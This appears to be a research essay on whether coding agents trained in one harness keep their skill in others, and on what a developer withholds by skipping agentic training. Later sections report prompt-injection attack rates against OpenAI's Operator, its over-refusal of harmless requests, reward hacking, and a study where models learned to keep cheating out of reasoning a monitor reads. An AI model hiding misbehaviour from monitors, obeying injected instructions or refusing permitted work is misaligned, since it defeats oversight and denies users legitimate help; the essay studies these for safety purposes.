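A company may train a model in its own coding tool, and a customer may then run it in a simple loop of about a hundred lines of code. Any general skills the model learned, such as planning, checking its work and recovering from mistakes, should help in both programs. But if training taught it the habits of one interface, the model and the company's tool will work well only together.

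Comparing the trained model's scores in two harnesses doesn't settle this, because one harness may be worse for every model. Suppose an untrained model repairs the calendar bug in 20% of attempts in harness A and 10% in harness B, and training in A raises these rates to 50% and 40%. The trained model does worse in B, yet the whole gain of 30 points carried over. The useful measure is the share of the gain that survives the move:

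$$\frac{s(\text{trained}, B) - s(\text{untrained}, B)}{s(\text{trained}, A) - s(\text{untrained}, A)}$$

Here $s$ is the success rate and A is the training harness. The share is 1 in this example, and would be 0 if the rate in B had stayed at 10%. Calculating the share requires four scores, and few studies report all four.

### Three ways to overfit

The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model released in July, lists three ways in which a model can become tied to its training harness:

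- Format overfitting. The model learns one way of writing actions. When a new harness expects another, it can no longer read many of the model's commands.
- Context-structure overfitting. The model relies on the order in which the harness arranges the history. It does worse when a new harness rearranges, shortens or summarises that history.
- Control-flow overfitting. The model relies on the harness to tell it when to reflect and when to stop. In a plain loop without those prompts, it fails to plan for itself.

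For instance, a harness might always run the tests after an edit and show the model the result. A model trained in that harness never has to decide to run the tests itself, so in a plain loop it may hand in its repair of the calendar program untested.

To help trained skill carry over, the KwaiKAT Team varies the harness during training. Some attempts run in mini-SWE-agent, which has a simple loop and never compresses the history. Others run in products such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands, which often shorten or reorganise it. The team also rewrites tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompts while keeping what the tools do. The same hidden tests score every version of a task, so only habits that help solve the task are rewarded in all of them. The team removes dependencies, cuts off outputs and makes commands fail at random so that the model learns to keep going when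 something breaks.

Training in another company's harness is technically awkward because the trainer needs the exact tokens the model wrote. A harness may summarise old turns, and converting the recorded text back into tokens can split it differently from the original. In the KwaiKAT Team's tests on tasks of about 200 turns, this happened in roughly 40% of samples. The team therefore placed a server between the harness and the model to record each token as the model produced it.

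The team tested the finished model in Claude Code on all six benchmarks, so those results don't measure how well the training carried over to a different harness.

### Imitation in one harness

Open models show overfitting clearly. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran several of them in four coding harnesses by intercepting each harness's calls and sending them to a model of their choice. The fine-tuned models had learned from recorded agent trajectories, in two cases exclusively from OpenHands. These are their scores on SWE-bench Verified, with the gain over the untrained model in brackets:

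| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% (+23.6) | 44.2% (+21.0) | 8.4% (−10.0) | 37.6% (+29.6) |
| SERA | 54.2% (+25.2) | 33.4% (+10.2) | 35.8% (+17.4) | 26.4% (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% (+21.5) | 50.8% (+27.6) | 26.2% (+7.8) | 15.6% (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
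| Nebius | 49.7% (+24.5) | 46.0% (+19.2) | 35.8% (+8.2) | 20.4% (+6.4) |

SWE-Lego's score of 8.4% in OpenCode is a clear case of format overfitting. OpenCode could not parse the model's tool calls, so most attempts contained no usable action, and the model did worse than it had before training.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the differences between harnesses, because each fine-tuned model's scores vary more across harnesses than its base model's. The gains suggest that fine-tuning is only part of the cause. It helped in 15 of the 16 combinations, and SWE-Lego, which was trained in OpenHands, gained more in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. The untrained Qwen3-32B also lost nearly three quarters of its score from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent, while SWE-Lego lost less than a third. Nebius, however, kept only about a quarter of its gain in the same move. The researchers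 took the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores from published results instead of running those tests themselves, so different test settings may account for some of the gaps.

Training a model on trajectories in several formats evidently does not guarantee that it will perform well across harnesses. Nex-N1 was trained this way and still did poorly in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent.

The researchers suspected that much of what fails to carry over is planning: how a model divides up the work, when it stops exploring and starts editing, and what it does after a failure. To test this, they had a stronger open model, GLM-4.7, write a plan and then carry it out inside Claude Code. They kept the 576 trajectories that solved their issues and trained Qwen3-Coder-30B to imitate them. They then ran the model in two harnesses that were not part of this training, both with and without a first turn in which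 it wrote its own plan:

| Harness | No plan, before | After | Own plan, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used in training) | 42.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 42.4% |

When the model planned first, training added 7.6 points in Claude Code, 2.0 in OpenCode and 5.2 in mini-SWE-agent. So about a quarter of the gain carried over to OpenCode and two thirds to mini-SWE-agent. The gain in OpenCode is ten issues out of 500 and could be chance, though all four differences outside Claude Code are gains.

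It is less certain that planning is what carried over. A copy trained only on the planning turns scored 53.8% in Claude Code without writing a plan, which the researchers take as evidence that it had learned planning habits. But those turns also included a lot of searching and reading files with Claude Code's tools, so the copy may have learned to use the tools as well as to plan.

A wrapper could also supply the plan. Without further training, Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 57.8% in Claude Code when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the plan. That is 2 points more than the trained model scored with its own plan, but it requires paying for a stronger model on every task.

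### Reinforcement learning in several harnesses

Those models all learned by imitation, whereas Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested reinforcement learning in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. They started with a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B and trained it on attempts at 183 tasks in four harnesses: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They kept a fifth harness, a minimal ReAct loop, for testing.

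When a model trains in several harnesses, GRPO can compare attempts within each harness or across all of them. Suppose four attempts at the calendar bug succeed in OpenHands and four fail in Aider. Within each harness, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from these attempts. If the algorithm pools all eight, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. Pooling yields more signal from the same data, but some of that signal reflects which harness the attempt ran in rather than how well the model worked. Le and colleagues trained one copy of the model with each method.

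Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate across the four training harnesses by only 0.48 points with separate groups and 0.77 with pooled ones, and even the larger gain could be zero. In the unseen harness, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points. The choice of harness affected scores far more, with averages ranging from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands. The pooled model searched, edited and tested about as often as it had before reinforcement learning, but moving it to another harness changed those frequencies a great deal.

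This is weak evidence against transfer, because there was hardly any gain to transfer. The model had 8 billion parameters and solved fewer than 10% of the issues. It also learned from a fixed set of old attempts instead of making new ones as it improved, although collecting new attempts once, halfway through, made no clear difference. No copy trained in a single harness, so the experiment can't show whether training in four harnesses was better than training in one.

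Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, got much larger gains from a stronger model. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,699 software tasks in three separate runs, each in a different harness, and tested each result on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had trained in:

| Harness | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands SDK | 64.0% | 70.4% | 6.4 points |
| Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% | 5.8 points |
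| OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% | 9.4 points |

The later scores are the highest each run reached, so they are slightly inflated. The OpenHands run scored 68.6% at its final check.

Training narrowed the spread between harnesses from 6.8 points to 3.8, and the model gained most in the harness where it had started lowest. One likely reason is that some of the model's training in OpenCode taught it how to use OpenCode itself. But some changes appeared in more than one run. In both OpenHands and Claude Code, the share of the model's output that was reasoning rather than tool calls rose from about a fifth to 39%. Because this change appeared in two harnesses, it may well carry over to a third.

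Du and colleagues did not move the three trained models between harnesses. Their evidence on transfer comes from KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, a version of the KwaiKAT Team's model built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It scored 3.4 points higher than that base model in Claude Code but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that a gain made in one harness may not carry over to another.

The KwaiKAT Team's own figures complicate that reading. In OpenCode, KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev beat its base model by 4.2 points, a larger gain than in Claude Code. The team names OpenHands among its training harnesses, but not OpenCode. If the Dev version had the same training, it improved in a harness that may not have been part of that training, but not in OpenHands, which was. On 500 issues, differences this small may also be partly due to chance.

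### A harness that changes during training

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) improves the harness and the model together instead of training the model to cope with any harness. The researchers started with Qwen3.5-9B in mini-SWE-agent. At intervals during training, GPT-5.6 Sol read the model's recent attempts, looked for recurring problems, and wrote new tools or automatic reminders. The researchers kept a change if it raised either the success rate or the share of attempts usable for training, without lowering the other.

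Late in training, the model ran fewer tests before submitting its repairs, even though it had a testing tool and reminders to use it. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the tool that prepares a patch to run the related tests automatically.

The finished model scored 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified with the new tools and 52.8% without them. To find out how much of that drop came from training the model with those tools, the researchers ran a second model in both harnesses. The second model had received the same kind of written advice during training but had used only the plain harness.

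| Test | Trained in the plain harness: plain | With new tools | Trained with the new tools: plain | With new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 54.2% | 52.8% | 57.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 28.0% | 33.3% | 29.6% | 37.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 34.6% | 36.9% | 35.0% | 39.7% |

The new tools raised the scores of the model that had never trained with them by 2.0, 5.3 and 2.3 points on the three tests, because they are good tools. They raised the scores of the model that had trained with them by 4.8, 7.7 and 4.7 points. Training with the tools therefore added between 2.4 and 2.8 points on each test. This is the cleanest estimate of how much a model gains from training with its harness, though it rests on one training run per model.

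The model trained with the new tools did not depend on them for most of its skill. In the plain harness, it did at least as well as the model trained there, and it scored 10.6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the untrained model, which scored 42.2%.

The same experiments show how dependence can arise. Another copy received hints during training that nearly gave away each answer, such as which function to change. It succeeded more often in training, but without the hints it scored 45.4%, below the 47.8% of a copy trained without any. The hints had let it skip finding the faulty code, so it got little practice at that. The advice that worked best explained when and why a kind of repair applies, but left the model to find the place and write the change. A harness that does too much of the work during training could weaken a model in the same way.

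### Company harnesses against plain loops

In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude does best in Claude Code and GPT in Codex, as they should if frontier models were closely tied to the products built around them. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on its own software and research tasks and compared the length of task that each model could complete half the time.

METR compared Claude Code with a plain ReAct loop for Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. Triframe is METR's own more elaborate harness, in which one copy of the model advises, several propose actions and several more rate them. METR resampled the results many times to gauge the uncertainty. Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of resamples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but that is too many to conclude that Codex was worse.

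At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 wrote a short report to a user who did not exist, with offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." This suggests a mismatch between the harness and the tasks, since Codex and Claude Code are designed for people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run without anyone watching. Opus 4.5 had a different problem in one Claude Code run. It made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

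METR used GPT-5 to keep the comparison direct, and conceded that GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI trained for coding, might do much better in Codex. It doubted that the improvement would more than double the length of the tasks the model could complete, but even a doubling would be a large effect. METR had also tried Codex with a later specialised model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and saw no major improvement over its own harnesses. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hardly changed the result either.

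Newer models give a mixed picture. As a baseline for their own method of improving harnesses, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, ran three models in a minimal harness and in the one made by each model's developer:

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1: minimal | Developer's | Terminal-Bench 2.1: minimal | Developer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 65.5% | 55.8% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
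| GLM-5.3 Flash | 63.4% | 60.2% | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.2% | 70.8% | 84.3% | 89.9% |

The minimal harness won every time on DeepSWE, and the developer's harness won every time on Terminal-Bench. If models worked much better in their developer's harness, it would have won on both. Which harness is better seems to depend more on the kind of task.

### What the adapted setup supplied on ARC-AGI-3

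The gap was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games whose rules and goals the agent must work out by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

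ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the adapted harness used in September with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra probably had the same one. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the history when it grows too long. Neither change gives the model information about the games that it hadn't already seen or worked out. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%.

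OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old turns raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it wrote to a sixth.

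A simple explanation for this is that an agent that loses its earlier conclusions would do worse at an unfamiliar game however it had been trained. It also looks like context-structure overfitting, since OpenAI notes that it trains its models with both features, but ARC Prize's results support the simpler explanation. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra should have had little private reasoning to lose, yet the adapted setup still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Keeping a usable history probably accounts for much of that increase.

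The fix apparently doesn't have to come from the model's developer, either. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its general-purpose, open-source agent harness, compared with the 30.16% listed in ARC Prize's *Results*. The two scores may come from different sets of games, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Why a harness can matter more than the pairing

These results can be compatible, because scores can differ between harnesses for reasons other than failed transfer. A harness can raise or lower the score of any model, trained or not, through what it lets the model see and do. This probably explains most of the 30-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 and much of the spread that Le and colleagues found. Their lowest scores came from Aider, where the model works by plain chat and makes no tool calls. By contrast, METR compared harnesses that all let the model act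 repeatedly and see the results, so a better design had less to add. The harness effects on GAIA and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard also reflect both what a harness offers any model and how well it suits a particular one.

Training can also tie a model's skill to a particular harness, a separate effect whose size depends on how varied the training was. A small model that imitates one harness's trajectories can fail completely when the command format changes, as SWE-Lego did in OpenCode. Developers of larger models now try to prevent this by varying the harness during training. The KwaiKAT Team did so, as did Moonshot AI with Kimi K3, according to Le and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the harnesses in which they trained Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. If plain loops were among them, METR's test shows only that the models did well in a familiar kind of program.

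Autonomy learned in training therefore seems to be at least partly general. Models that had clearly gained from training usually still beat their untrained versions in a new harness. The main exception was SWE-Lego, which did worse than its untrained version in OpenCode. Qwen3-Coder-30B's gain in OpenCode was small enough to be chance. Most of this evidence comes from models that have about 32 billion parameters or fewer and learned by imitation. Du and colleagues have released their three trained models, so anyone with enough computing power could run each one in the other two harnesses. Combined with their published scores, those six results would show what share of the gain carries over after reinforcement learning on a stronger model.

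## What a developer achieves by leaving agentic training out

An agent keeps most of its trained skill when moved to another harness, so the company that trained it has little control over what other people build with it. A developer might therefore release only an assistant that answers questions and does not act on its own, and never train it on tasks that use tools.

Without agentic training, the assistant would be a much weaker agent. For instance, agentic training more than tripled Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's score on SWE-bench Verified. But other people can make up some of that difference by wrapping the model or training it themselves, and the developer's training in reasoning and conversation may make that easier.

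### Wrapping the assistant

Wrapping requires only access to the model. A version of GPT-4 that had little more than assistant training scored 30% on METR's tasks when run in METR's basic loop.

Outsiders also no longer have to design the harness by hand. In *HarnessX* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly revised the harness around another model. The share of tasks solved within two attempts rose in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 14.5 points on average. Models with lower starting scores gained more on ALFWorld's household games, where Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0 points, GPT-5.4 gained 20.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2. But Sonnet lost 14 points on a customer-service benchmark in a single round, after several similar edits had built up, and took two more rounds to recover.

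*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B in an optimised harness beat Qwen3-32B in a basic one on HotpotQA. It also points out that even rare successes on previously unreachable tasks can be a foundation for further learning. A wrapper can therefore supply the first successful trajectories that someone else needs to train the model.

These studies used recent models, which had probably learned some tool use, so a model trained only as a chat assistant might respond differently. An outsider who wraps a chat model pays for engineering time and for extra model calls on every task, but not for training.

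### Training the released weights

If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can add the missing training, most cheaply by imitation. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) spent about $2,000, including the cost of generating the data, to train the coding agent SERA this way. It solves about half of SWE-bench Verified.

Their method needs a stronger model as a teacher, but no tests. For the calendar program, it would point the teacher at a randomly chosen function, such as the one that handles leap years, and tell it vaguely that there is a certain type of bug nearby. The teacher makes a change and writes it up as a request. It then starts again with only the request and tries to reproduce the change. The researchers compare the two patches by calculating

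$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|},$$

the share of lines in the first patch $P_1$ that also appear in the second patch $P_2$. They keep the second trajectory for training if the overlap is high enough, for example at least half. Because the method runs no tests, it works on almost any code. About 8,000 trajectories from one codebase, at a cost of $1,300, were enough for the trained model to match its teacher on that codebase.

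Outsiders can also download trajectories that someone else has paid to generate. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* contains 258,000 trajectories, of which 155,000 passed their tests. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on this collection raised its score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.4%, about twice what it scored in OpenHands before fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning usually costs more, but some runs are now cheap. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports training a research agent for about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for an earlier agent called DR Tulu. It used more detailed scoring and needed 140 training steps to match what DR Tulu reached in 1,900. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) give running times but no prices. The figures from *SERA* and *DEEPRUBRIC* both work out at about $2 per GPU-hour, which allows rough estimates for the others:

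| Agent | Method | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B coding agent (Shen and colleagues) | Imitation | 960 | $2,000 |
| Research agent (*DEEPRUBRIC*) | Mostly reinforcement learning | 753 | $1,700 |
| 8B agent (*Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*) | Reinforcement learning | 288 | about $600 |
| 32B coding agent (*Correctness vs Efficiency*) | Reinforcement learning | 4,096 | about $8,000 |
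| DeepSWE-Preview, 32B (Together AI) | Reinforcement learning | 9,216 | about $18,000 |

These costs are for single runs, and newer GPUs may rent for more than $2 an hour. The coding experiment in *Correctness vs Efficiency* took six runs, which would cost about $49,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Larger models also need more hardware. Mehta and colleagues used 64 H200 GPUs to train a trillion-parameter model on 1,700 tasks, and paying experts to write those tasks may have cost more than the computing.

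Even so, a small company could afford most of these runs. Imitation is limited mainly by the teacher's ability. Shen and colleagues note that a student seldom exceeds its teacher by much, so reinforcement learning may be the only way to make progress at the frontier. If every developer left agentic training out, outsiders would have no strong teacher to copy. If only one did, it would withhold much less, because outsiders could copy other companies' agents.

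A developer that keeps its weights private can still let customers train the model through a fine-tuning service. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour of training for o4-mini, so its four-hour example run costs $400. ZenML's *Agent Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Production AI Agents* describes a version of the service in which customers trained models through live tool calls, using their own rewards. These customers were improving an existing agent, since o4-mini could already use tools, but the service still shows that outsiders can train a model this way at low cost.

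Hosted fine-tuning also gives the developer control that it would lose by releasing open weights, which nobody can withdraw once people have copied them. OpenAI checks the customer's data before training, tests the resulting model afterwards, and can close the service. In May 2026 it gave notice that customers will not be able to start new self-serve training jobs after 6 January 2027. According to an email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, models that customers have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

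### Spillover from reasoning and conversation

The developer might still train the assistant to reason about code, one answer at a time. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Kimi-Dev* how much such training helps a model that later becomes an agent. They trained Qwen2.5-72B on separate steps of a repair, such as finding the right file, rewriting the code and writing a test that catches the bug. A fixed program joined the steps, so the model never had to decide what to do next.

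They then had the model imitate 5,016 agent trajectories recorded from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified in an agent loop, about as many issues as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The earlier training greatly reduced the number of trajectories the model needed. With about 100, it matched the best result the original Qwen model reached with any number up to 5,016. Shen and colleagues estimate that such a trajectory costs about $0.52 to produce, so 100 would cost roughly $52. Training on so little text should take only a few GPU-hours.

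Reasoning practice may not explain all of the head start. Before the model practised the separate steps, Yang and colleagues trained it further on about 150 billion tokens. More than half of these came from repeated passes over synthetic data that included examples of reasoning and of agents at work. Once a model had seen 200 trajectories, this stage alone gave it about as much of a head start as the full training did.

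The later stages seemed to help with long runs. After imitating all the trajectories, the original Qwen model gained little from more than about 50 turns, while the fully trained one kept improving beyond 70. But without any example trajectories, the model was a worse agent after reinforcement learning on single steps than just before it, perhaps because it had become too used to the fixed format. In this case, spillover mainly made it easier for someone else to turn the model into an agent.

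Conversation training can also build skills that agents need. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work by their group in which training on single responses improved a model's ability to retain instructions over several turns by 22.1 points. In another project by the group, agentic training on office work, with no software tasks, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. A developer who leaves out only some kinds of agentic task may therefore withhold less capability than intended. Claude's quick progress from a calculator and a text editor to other programs also suggests this. But skills do not always transfer. Zhai and colleagues found that training on 200 search questions did not change the number of mathematics problems their model could solve.

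### Restraint that training can add

A developer who leaves agentic training out also gives up a chance to train the agent in restraint. Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI gave its model 100 requests like those it expected from users. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Five of these were possibly severe or hard to undo, such as an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

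OpenAI then trained the model to ask the user before completing a purchase, sending an email or taking similar actions. In a test with 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimates that these confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The model also learned to decline some tasks, such as bank transfers, and did so in 94% of test cases. Refusals learned in chat don't fully carry over to agents, so developers need to train and test them again in agentic settings.

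The third trained safeguard protects against prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. OpenAI tested 31 attacks that had worked on earlier versions of the model. The model was susceptible to 62% of them without any protection, 47% with a warning in its prompt, and 23% in its final form. A wrapper can supply the warning, but in this test the warning alone left the model about twice as susceptible as the final version.

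Other safeguards worked outside the model. OpenAI blocked Operator from visiting many gambling sites and gun retailers, among others. On email sites, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user stopped paying attention. A separate monitor checked the screen for prompt injections. It caught 99% of 77 attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. After testers found new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day.

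A third party's wrapper would lack different safeguards depending on which model it used:

| Safeguard in Operator | Wrapper around a chat model | Wrapper around Operator's model |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before purchases and emails | Lacks the training, but can require approval in code | Keeps the training |
| Declines some tasks | Has only the refusals learned in chat | Keeps the training |
| Ignores hostile instructions | Lacks the training | Keeps the training |
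| Blocklist | Must build its own | Must build its own |
| Watch mode | Must build its own | Receives warnings about sensitive sites, but must build the pause |
| Injection monitor | Must build its own | Receives OpenAI's injection checks |

The last column describes the version that OpenAI offered to other developers from March 2025. OpenAI warned that these developers could change the model's standing instructions, and that this made it easier to get around its training. Some of Operator's restraint came from those instructions. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces an instruction to ask before the final step of any task with external side effects. A developer building a wrapper can copy that instruction or leave it out.

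Restraint can make an agent less useful. Operator's first model refused 45% of harmless requests in one of OpenAI's tests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that in the later version, based on o3, the rate of unnecessary refusals on agentic tasks fell from 30% to 13%, while the model refused more of the harmful requests.

An outsider who turns a plain assistant into an agent has to add this restraint separately, and may not bother. Leaving agentic training out can therefore make agents less careful as well as less capable.

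### Christiano's case for readable agents

There is also a safety argument for relying on wrappers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made it in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), when AutoGPT was the best-known example of an agent. Christiano compared agents made of language models that perform understandable steps with systems optimised end to end for a result, and gave three reasons to think the former safer:

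- At each step, the model does something that a person would approve of, given the goal. Nobody has to define a measurable target, so the agent has less reason to learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted.
- A better harness makes it possible to reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. Christiano thought this would reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims.
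- People can read the steps, understand what the system is doing and intervene.

The argument compares systems of equal ability. Christiano was unsure whether better wrappers were good overall, because they could also speed up investment in AI.

The most serious objection is that using a wrapper no longer guarantees the kind of agent Christiano had in mind. A simple loop around a 2026 frontier model produces a readable list of steps, but the model has usually learned which steps to take from rewards for finishing tasks. In that case, the first reason no longer applies, however simple the wrapper. End-to-end training also tends to produce better agents, so developers have a strong incentive to use it.

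Outcome-based training may also weaken the third reason, by making the model's written reasoning a poorer guide to its actions. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on programming, mathematics and formal proofs. Rewarding task success alone could make the reasoning less informative to a monitor. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor delayed cheating but made the problem worse, because the models learned to keep the cheating out of their reasoning.

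Evidence from larger models is more reassuring. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, which found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for frontier models did not make their reasoning materially harder to monitor. Reading the models' reasoning revealed far more misbehaviour than watching their actions alone. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one and was easier to monitor, which supports Christiano's preference for weaker models that do more of their work where people can see it. But developers have increased their use of reinforcement learning since then, so the result may not hold for late-2026 models.

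Developers may also be able to repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) worked with three models whose reasoning had become a poor guide to their behaviour. They trained the models to increase the mutual information between reasoning and output, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. This restored most or all of the lost monitorability. How readable an agent's reasoning remains therefore seems to depend on what its developer rewards, as well as on whether it was trained end to end.

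In the same post, Christiano also argues against leaving an ability undeveloped. If companies spend billions on models and only millions on turning them into agents, a small investment later can produce a sudden jump in what AI can do. Christiano guessed that speeding up progress by a day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, because it would use up the easy improvements. A capable assistant released without agentic training could create the same problem if someone else can supply much of what is missing for a few thousand dollars.
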